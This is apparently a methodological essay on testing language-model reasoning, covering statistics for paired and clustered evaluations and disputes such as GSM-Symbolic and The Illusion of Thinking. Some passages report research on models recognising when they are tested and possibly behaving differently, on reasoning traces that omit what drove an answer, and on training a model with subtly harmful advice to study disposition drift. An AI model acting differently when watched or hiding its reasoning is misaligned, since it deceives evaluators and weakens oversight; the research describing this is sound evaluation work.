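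Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after a change. The study is about shifts in a model's behaviour after further training, not about reasoning, but the argument applies to any comparison between two conditions. It is only partly right, because a constant error can also shrink the difference. In one check, Kaplan's judge recognised 77% of harmful medical answers and never flagged a correct one. With that judge, a true rise of 40 percentage points in harmful answers would show up as a rise of about 31.

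To check the judge, people should label a sample of replies from every condition without seeing the judge's labels. Kaplan used 60 replies, and the judge agreed with the reviewers on 96% of those that took a clear position. An AI assistant was the only reviewer for 40 of the 60, which makes this agreement weaker evidence that the judge is accurate.

Scoring the same replies twice with the same judge won't reveal errors the judge makes consistently, so a second judge from another company is more informative. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the results for most models barely changed. But the standard deviation for Gemini's own answers fell from 2.0 points to 0.5, so most of the apparent variation had come from the judge. Labels for *how* a model reached its answer need even more checking, as the disputes over silent bypass showed.

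### Comparing the same items

Once the scores are reliable, the tester can compare the originals with the variants. Here are invented results for 100 problems, each with one variant.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 60 | 18 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 16 |

Accuracy fell from 78% to 66%. A test that treats these as scores on two unrelated sets of problems gives p ≈ 0.06, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. But they are the same problems, and 76 of them had the same result both times. McNemar's test uses only the other 24. If rewording made no difference, each of those would be equally likely to change in either direction, so about 12 should go each way. The statistic measures how far the results are from that even split:

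χ² = (18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 6.0

This gives p ≈ 0.014. With so few changed answers, the exact version of the test is safer. It calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 in 24 tosses of a fair coin, which gives p ≈ 0.023.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing two models' scores question by question, because this reduces the variance of the difference between them. If the scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves that variance. One model's scores on original questions and their variants will usually be more strongly correlated, so pairing should help more.

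McNemar's test detects a change in accuracy, not instability. In the ordering puzzles described at the start, 278 of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right. The statistic is only 2.2 (p ≈ 0.14), although a third of the answers changed. To test for instability, the tester runs the originals a second time and records whether each item's result changed on the rerun and whether it changed after rewording. McNemar's test can then compare those two sets of yes-or-no results.

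Cochran's Q tests whether accuracy is the same across three or more versions. If it isn't, the tester can compare the versions in pairs, but must allow for the number of comparisons. When there are no real differences, twenty tests at the 5% level still produce one false alarm on average. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such a correction to every pair of models, including those a user might prefer not to report.

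### Why 5,000 variants are not 5,000 items

GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates with 50 variants each. A model that can't solve one kiwi problem will probably fail most of the other 49, so those failures are not 49 new pieces of evidence. The number of independent items that the whole set is worth is

n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of templates, m is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. If ρ is 0, variants of the same template are no more alike than variants of different ones. If ρ is 1, the model gets all the variants of a template right or all of them wrong. At ρ = 0.5, the 5,000 variants are worth 5,000 / 25.5, or about 196 items. Treating them as 5,000 makes the standard error about five times too small.

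A correlation that high is plausible. When Długosz and colleagues ran the problems on Gemma-2-27B, the model got every version right or every version wrong for 56 of the 100 templates. Miller measured the effect on other benchmarks using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. On MGSM, where each problem appears in ten languages, it was nearly twice the naive one.

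Writing more base problems is therefore better than writing more variants of each. The table shows the effective sample size of 1,000 variants at ρ = 0.5.

| Base problems | Variants of each | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 39 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 |
| 500 | 2 | 667 |

These figures apply to accuracy on the variants. For the *drop* in accuracy from originals to variants, the relevant correlation is between the changes in score within a template. This correlation is usually lower because the template's basic difficulty cancels out.

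The simplest way to analyse clustered results is to resample by template. A program draws 100 templates at random from the 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the answers that belong to each drawn template, calculates the drop in accuracy, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these drops is the 95% confidence interval. Resampling individual answers instead would wrongly treat all 5,000 as independent.

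A mixed model gives each template its own level of difficulty:

log(odds of a correct answer) = β₀ + β₁ · variant + u_t

Here "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and u_t is the easiness of template t. The effect of interest, β₁, is usually reported as an odds ratio, e^β₁, which is below 1 if the variants are harder. Unlike plain resampling, this method lets the tester add other possible causes to the equation, such as the size of the numbers.

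An odds ratio can make a drop in accuracy look alarming, so the drop in percentage points should appear beside it. For the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the mixed model used by Długosz and colleagues gave an odds ratio of 0.43, which means that the odds of success on a given template more than halved. Overall accuracy fell only from 69.0% to 61.1%, an odds ratio of 0.71. The two ratios differ because many templates are so easy or so hard for the model that even a large change in the odds hardly affects its accuracy.

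**How many items to write.** Kaplan uses a convenient rule: a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors. If each base problem has one variant, the number of problems needed to detect a drop of size d is roughly

n ≈ 7.8c / d²

where c is the share of problems whose result changes in either direction. Suppose a pilot finds that 15% of the results change. The tester then needs about 120 problems to detect a drop of 10 points, 470 for five points and nearly 3,000 for two. With only 100 problems, drops smaller than about 11 points will often go undetected.

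Running each item several times helps, but each extra run helps less. In Miller's example, two runs reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four runs by a half, while no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Lowering the temperature to zero is a poor alternative, because the model may then always get a true-or-false question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. That widens the differences between questions, which only more questions can average out.

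### GSM-Symbolic, from claim to re-analysis

The GSM-Symbolic debate involved nearly all of these problems. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues arranged their 5,000 variants into 50 sets, each with one version of every template. Scores varied from set to set, even though only names and numbers differed. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Also, 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than on a typical new set, often by more than one standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues took both results as signs that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

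Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the variation was to be expected. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its scores have a standard deviation of four points and will often range from 72 to 88. Gemma2-9B's scores varied less than this calculation predicts (3.0 points instead of 4.1), probably because every set contained the same mix of easy and hard templates.

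Their second objection was that the new problems might be harder. In the GSM-Symbolic paper's example template, a boy has 62 toys in the original problem but between 100 and 500 in the new versions. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two models would get all the sums in this template right if they used the right method. Using numbers closer to the original would raise Phi-3.5-mini's success rate by 4.5 points and Llama3-8b-instruct's by 0.8. Phi-3.5-mini's total reported drop was 5.9 points, but one template isn't enough to tell how much of that came from arithmetic.

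They also tested each model's change for significance. Only four of the 25 changes were significant: Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse on the new problems, while Llama3-8b did better. Two of these results are also doubtful because the table that Mirzadeh and colleagues published appears to contain copying errors. It gives Gemma-7b exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new problems as its instruction-trained version, although the two differ by 17 points on the originals. Llama3-8b also has the same figures as its instruction-trained version, although those two differ by 13 points on the originals. When Długosz and colleagues ran the models again, Gemma-7b barely changed (48.0% to 47.7%) and Llama-3-8B did worse on the new problems rather than better.

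Ivanova and colleagues had no results for individual questions, so they couldn't pair the originals with their variants or allow for clustering. They did find weak evidence of a general drop across model families. The p-value was 0.047 using the largest model from each of seven families and 0.078 using the smallest.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to the blog post in a later version of their paper. Their test had found significant changes for most models, but it treated the score on the original problems as exact. That score came from 100 answers, so it has a standard error of four points at 80% accuracy. They accepted that their results were not significant under the blog post's assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. In their view, anyone who understands a school maths problem will solve it again when only the names change, so the chance of success on problems already solved should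 be close to 100%, a standard Gemma2-9B didn't meet.

This point about flips is fair, and a test of average accuracy can't refute it. But it doesn't establish what causes the flips, because even without random sampling, a new name can change which of two nearly tied words the model outputs.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also defended their choice of numbers. They extracted the calculations from the solutions of the instruction-trained model Gemma2-9b-it and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. In a problem with four calculations, that 0.6-point difference would lower the model's accuracy by about two points.

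Długosz and colleagues, who submitted their re-test for review in May 2026, had results for every question. For their re-analysis, they fitted mixed models to 2,000 resamples of the templates. They measured the size of the numbers in each problem by adding the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written as digits. The kiwi problem, with 44 and 58, scores 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4, and the version with 4,417 and 58,263 scores 8.4.

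The table covers the eight of 20 models with a significant change. It gives their accuracy, the p-value before and after Holm's correction for 20 tests, and the odds ratio with and without adjusting for the size of the numbers.

| Model | Originals | Variants | p | Corrected p | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
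| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.432 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.588 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.443 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.588 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.432 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

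After correction, only Phi-2's drop is significant. Adjusting for the size of the numbers made the effect non-significant in the last four models, which is the basis for saying that larger numbers account for half the cases. The odds ratios support a weaker claim. Phi-3.5-mini's ratio moved much closer to 1, so larger numbers probably explain much of its drop. Gemma-2b's ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of the effect remains, and it lost significance because the estimate was too uncertain.

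Phi-2 clearly did worse on the variants, by 20 points. The small open models as a group probably did somewhat worse too. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and the average score fell by 5.3 points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because many of the models are closely related and all of them answered the same 100 originals. If those originals happened to be a little easier than their variants, for instance because they used smaller numbers, nearly every model would score lower on the variants.

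The evidence does not support the broader claim that language models in general can't reason. Even in the 2024 figures, GPT-4o's score barely changed and o1-mini's rose by 1.5 points. The re-analysis covers only open models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't settle the question for larger ones, and every model in the debate is now old. The drops on GSM-NoOp were significant for all 25 models, but the dispute there is about whether the added clauses were irrelevant.

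The size of a drop can also depend on details that nobody meant to test. When Długosz and colleagues tried to reproduce the original set-up, Gemma-2-2b solved 24% of the original problems, compared with 46% in the 2024 paper. They suspect that differences in model versions or prompt format caused this gap, which is much larger than most of the drops under dispute.

### Reporting a null result as a bound

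Twelve of the 20 models showed no significant change, but they may still have been affected. Gemma-2-27b-it fell from 90.0% to 87.6%, an odds ratio of 0.58 (95% interval 0.14 to 1.81). That interval is compatible with a large fall in the odds, no change or a moderate rise. A finding of "no significant difference" is of little use unless the tester also reports how large a difference the test could have missed.

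Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. Suppose a tester runs 200 problems with one variant each. The model answers eight correctly only in the original and six only in the variant, so its accuracy drops by one percentage point.

1. The standard error of the change is √(14 − 2²/200) / 200, or about 1.9 points.
2. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from a drop of 4.1 points to a rise of 2.1.
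3. The equivalence bound is therefore ±4.1 points.

The tester can report that rewording changed accuracy by no more than about four points in either direction. If the plan set five points as the smallest change that matters, this is good evidence that the model passes. If it set three, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more problems. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method uses two tests, one for too large a rise and one for too large a fall, each at the 5% level.

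A flip rate of zero also needs an upper bound. If none of 100 independent items flips, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would produce no flips in 100 items about 5% of the time. In general, the upper bound is about three divided by the number of items.

The bound can differ greatly between parts of the same test. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and looked for changes in its answers to other questions. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest showed no detectable change, and the test could reliably detect a shift as small as 3.2 points. On requests for harmful help, the smallest reliably detectable shift was 14.7 points, so a null result there would have been much weaker evidence that the answers hadn't changed. The bound also applies only to the settings used. With reasoning off,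 the same model gave the approved answer to the self-interest questions 30 points less often than a version trained only on sound advice.

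## What a failure shows about the underlying process

Statistics can show that rewording a problem lowers a model's accuracy, but not why. To infer a process from a pattern of errors, the tester has to consider how likely each candidate process was to produce that pattern. Errors that had a 90% chance of occurring under one explanation and an 80% chance under another barely favour the first. A result is strong evidence for one explanation only if it was unlikely under the others, so the tester lists what each explanation predicts before the first run.

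Most arguments about failed probes involve two explanations. One is that the model was matching patterns, reproducing solutions that resemble its training data. The other is that it had a sound method but something stopped it from carrying the method out.

### Competence and performance

The idea that a system can have a method and still fail to use it comes from linguistics. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky distinguished what a speaker knows of a language (competence) from what the speaker says on a particular occasion (performance). People who know the grammar of their language can still lose track of long sentences.

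*Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to AI. Image classifiers confidently give labels such as "baseball" to some images that look like abstract patterns to people. This difference may come from the task rather than from what each sees, because a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people have to choose from the same list, they often pick the same label as the machine. Firestone recommends giving both sides the same constraints, or adapting the task to each, before concluding that they differ in ability.

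Any failure can be excused as a performance limit rather than a lack of ability, so a performance explanation is worth taking seriously only if it specifies the limit and predicts what happens when that limit is removed. For example, *Darmok* (2026) gave models whole championship cryptic crosswords in a single prompt. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 filled in every grid correctly whenever they returned a complete reply, but some attempts by Gemini models ran out of tokens first. When the limit was raised to 65,536 tokens, all nine new attempts at the three hardest puzzles finished, and 268 of 270 answers were right. Judged by accuracy alone, the unfinished replies would have looked like an inability to solve crosswords.

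### The case for each explanation

Some people interpret failures of invariance as signs of pattern matching. They argue, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did about GSM-Symbolic, that a sound method for solving a word problem doesn't depend on the names in it. Changing the names doesn't make the problem longer or harder, so a shortage of space or effort can't explain a changed answer. The riddle experiments by Fascendini and colleagues support the argument better, because models that had memorised a riddle were more likely to fail the version without the trick. It is hard to see how a limit on output length or an awkward answer format would produce that link.

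The opposing argument is that tests include requirements unrelated to the method, and that failures often disappear when those requirements are removed. Claude Opus 5 rejected all the impossible mechanics problems once the prompt asked it to explain any defect. Much of the apparent weakness on irrelevant clauses disappeared when an auditor removed the clauses that could reasonably be read as relevant.

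Length is another such demand. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task, so that they only had to carry out the steps. They still failed as the task grew longer, which the paper attributes to mistakes in execution, not an inability to reason. Models were also more likely to err when their context contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

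### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute between these explanations began in June 2025, when an Apple team that included several authors of GSM-Symbolic tested reasoning models on puzzles that can grow without any change in their rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
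- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a line swap sides by sliding or jumping. With n of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones.

The models included o3-mini, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which were each paired with a version that didn't reason first. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and most runs allowed up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move counted as failure.

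On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions of the models did at least as well as the reasoning versions. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. The reasoning traces also became shorter as the puzzles approached that size, although the models had plenty of tokens left.

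Two results are evidence for pattern matching. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12, although the first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are exactly the 10-disk solution. It also solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but went wrong at about the fourth move of a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large river-crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

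### The replies

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiment. At about 10 tokens a move, a 64,000-token reply has room for at most 12 disks, and the original study tested puzzles with more. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, so a lack of room can't explain the collapse with eight disks. Lawsen accepts that models failed well before the limit and argues that they chose to stop early. One model in an informal replication wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

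Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen concedes there were too few trials for firm statistics. Writing the program shows that a model can state the method, but this is a standard exercise that probably appears many times in training data. Shojaee and colleagues reply that success therefore reveals little about whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

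Lawsen's most damaging point was that some of the river crossing puzzles had no solution. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river crossings with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They note that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers regard this as further evidence of weak reasoning, since following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. But it also suggests that finding the method wasn't the difficulty, as a performance explanation predicts. The result for Checker Jumping is weaker evidence, because the algorithm there was a general search that tries possible moves and backtracks, without telling the model which move to make.

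### Why steady slips look like a collapse

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction of the pattern-matching view in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. A model that follows a real algorithm should get worse gradually as a puzzle grows, while one that relies on learned patterns should fail abruptly, contradict itself and not transfer its skill to other puzzles. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles and reported abrupt falls in accuracy, often of more than 50%. Improvements on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

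The abruptness of the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about the underlying process, because even a fixed error rate per move produces a steep drop. By a formula in the same paper, if each move is right with probability p, a solution of L moves is right with probability p^L. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles L.

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% of moves are right |
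|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A system that follows the right algorithm but slips once in a hundred moves would appear to collapse at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 255 moves to solve. It would usually make its first error long before the end. As Shojaee and colleagues say, early errors are evidence against the explanation that a model ran out of room to write its answer, but they are consistent with occasional slips.

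Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that p^L doesn't fit real data well and proposed a better curve. They assume that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier tokens to use, add up over a long task until they push the output to a wrong token. The curve has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to

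a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Nothing breaks at any particular length, although the drop in accuracy looks like a threshold.

They tested the curve with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and supplied a rule that gives the disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed, and it followed the curve. A good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that attention is the cause, but an experiment on multiplication supports the idea. Labelling each digit with its place value should make the right digit easier to pick out, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to do this, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

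Errors of the kind Raju and Netrapalli describe arise inside the network before any sampling, so turning sampling off wouldn't remove them. Their account is therefore compatible with Shojaee and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero, from which they concluded that random sampling wasn't the cause.

### Splitting the puzzle into steps

Asking for shorter outputs didn't prevent failure in two studies, which suggests that long outputs weren't the cause. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, and it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks legally back and forth without making progress. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had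 a model make one move at a time through an interface that showed the resulting position, and this didn't delay the collapse either.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did get through 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate call to a model for every move, so no call had to deal with a long history. They also discarded replies with warning signs such as bad formatting, and sampled each move until one answer led every other by k votes. If a model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

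p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At 99% accuracy, a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 100 million, which gives a 99% chance of finishing without a mistake. Relatively small models without reasoning training were enough.

Voting can't correct an error that most samples share, so this success shows that the right move was nearly always the most common answer. But the researchers had decided how to divide the task, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a model could organise it alone. *LEAD* (2026) likewise reports that long tasks of this kind need splitting, but its method also checks a few steps ahead to leave enough context for correcting errors.

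On the solvable river crossings, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded even with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. That puzzle is long but easy, because two pairs can cross and one pair return, over and over, until everyone is across after 197 trips. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work. It solved the two-person boat puzzles easily, although the models Shojaee and colleagues tested had failed to solve the three-pair puzzle with a boat of that size.

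The collapse was therefore real for those models, and neither output limits nor unsolvable puzzles explain most of it. For Tower of Hanoi, accumulated execution errors are now the better explanation, though they don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at an earlier move with 12 disks than with 10. They also don't explain failure at the fourth move of a river crossing, where a misread rule, weak search or unfamiliarity is more likely. In one printed trace, Claude writes that the rule about agents is unclear, then reports a violation where there is none. These results don't show that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier. They come from early-2025 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed some of the tests those models failed.

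### What people do on the same probes

Shojaee and colleagues did not test people. Most people would make a mistake if they had to write out 255 Tower of Hanoi moves in one go without a board, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't understand the rules. A fair comparison would give people and models the same aids.

Human reasoning also changes with content even when the logic stays the same. In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, Griggs and Cox (1982) asked students which of four cards they had to turn over to check a rule. Nearly three quarters chose correctly when the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, but none did when a rule of the same form concerned letters and numbers.

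In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. People accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. They would also count as pattern matchers by the standard that GSM-Symbolic applies to language models.

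*Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) found similar effects in language models. This doesn't prove that people and models reason alike, because familiar content can help very different processes. A student may solve the beer problem by imagining how to catch a rule-breaker, while a model may solve it because its training data contain many discussions of drinking ages. To find out whether people and models share a process, a tester would have to check whether they fail on the same individual items and whether the same changes help both. In the riddle study, removing the trick helped people and hurt the models.

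### Why a pass is ambiguous too

A model may pass because it has seen the test. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models scored lower on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although human contestants had done better in 2025. The most likely reason is that the 2024 problems were in the training data. Changing the numbers or names in a question doesn't fully prevent this, because a developer can also train on thousands of examples from a published template. The model then becomes invariant to that kind of change but perhaps to no other, so the tester needs to hold back whole kinds of change, not just individual items.

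A model may also recognise that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that spots an artificial problem may check its work more carefully than it would for an ordinary user, which would inflate its score on a test of recovery. Test items that resemble real requests reduce this risk. Searching the traces for remarks about being tested helps less, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

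Third, the model may have reached the answer by a route the trace doesn't show, as in a silent bypass. A tester can check for this by putting a hint to the answer in the question. If the model gives the hinted answer only when the hint is there, and its trace never mentions the hint, the trace has left out something that affected the answer.

### Looking inside the model

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a model works out its answer as it writes its reasoning trace or has the answer before it starts writing. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) calls the first possibility "talk-to-think" and the second "think-to-talk".

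Researchers gave models small sums such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and trained activation probes to read the values of A and B at every point in the text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the trace began identified A correctly 18% of the time and B 50% of the time. During the trace, both figures rose to nearly 100%. All nine models they tested showed the same pattern.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers copied some of its activations from a problem whose answer was 7 into a run whose answer should have been 6, and checked whether the output changed to 7. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, activations copied from the trace often changed the answer, while those copied from the question had little effect. The information about B that the probes had partly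 detected in the question made almost no difference to what Qwen2.5-7B wrote.

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, by a company that studies the internals of neural networks, reports a different result for easier questions. It compares three ways of predicting the final answer partway through a trace, mainly in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B:

- a probe reads the model's activations
- the researchers interrupt the model and make it answer at once
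- another model reads the trace so far and guesses where it is heading

On MMLU questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were often correct from the start, while the model reading the trace lagged behind. Goodfire calls this performative reasoning, meaning the text looks like deliberation although the answer is already available. On the much harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Smaller models, for which the MMLU questions were harder, relied more on their traces.

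The two studies are compatible, because the sums need several steps and many MMLU questions need only a fact. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7% of the accuracy, so most of the text there was unnecessary. Whether a model needs its trace to reach the answer depends on how hard the question is for that model. A tester who plants an error in the trace of an easy problem may therefore see excellent recovery only because the model never needed the trace.

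Words such as "wait" appeared twice as often in traces where the probe had low confidence. But individual uses did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so these words are somewhat informative about a whole trace but a poor guide to when a model changes its answer.

Internal evidence can also help explain a particular failure. When Llama-3.2-3B got one of the sums wrong, Kudo and colleagues could often read the right value from its activations at an earlier step. This suggests that the model could do the sum but made an error in carrying it out, because a model that couldn't do the sum probably wouldn't have had the value.

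Models can also reach wrong answers in different ways. In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) labelled the steps in traces from four small reasoning models and found that failed traces more often got stuck in checking. They split the failed traces into long and short at 100 steps. In the long ones, the model typically proposed an answer about a quarter of the way through and kept returning to it. In the short ones, it proposed an answer later and soon stopped. Some of this difference comes from splitting the traces by length, since a longer trace has more room to return to an answer.

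### What neither kind of evidence settles

When a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't read. On MMLU, Goodfire's simplest probes, which read one token at a time, were right at most 32% of the time, barely above chance, while probes that combined information from many tokens reached 88%. Kudo and colleagues used simple probes, so their conclusion that the answer doesn't exist before the trace depends heavily on the copying experiments. Because the researchers fixed the text of the trace, those experiments show that the answer depends on the trace, but not what led the model to write that trace.

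Findings about single-digit sums in models with 3 to 34 billion parameters may also not hold for much larger models working on long problems.

Sometimes neither "reasoning" nor "pattern matching" is the right description. Raju and Netrapalli tested three models on ordinary addition. As the numbers grew longer, two models' errors followed a smooth curve, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not. When the prompt made Gemini work through the digits by a fixed procedure, its errors fitted the curve. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it had been choosing different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it had a sound method for addition but did not always use it, and testing at a single length would not have revealed this.
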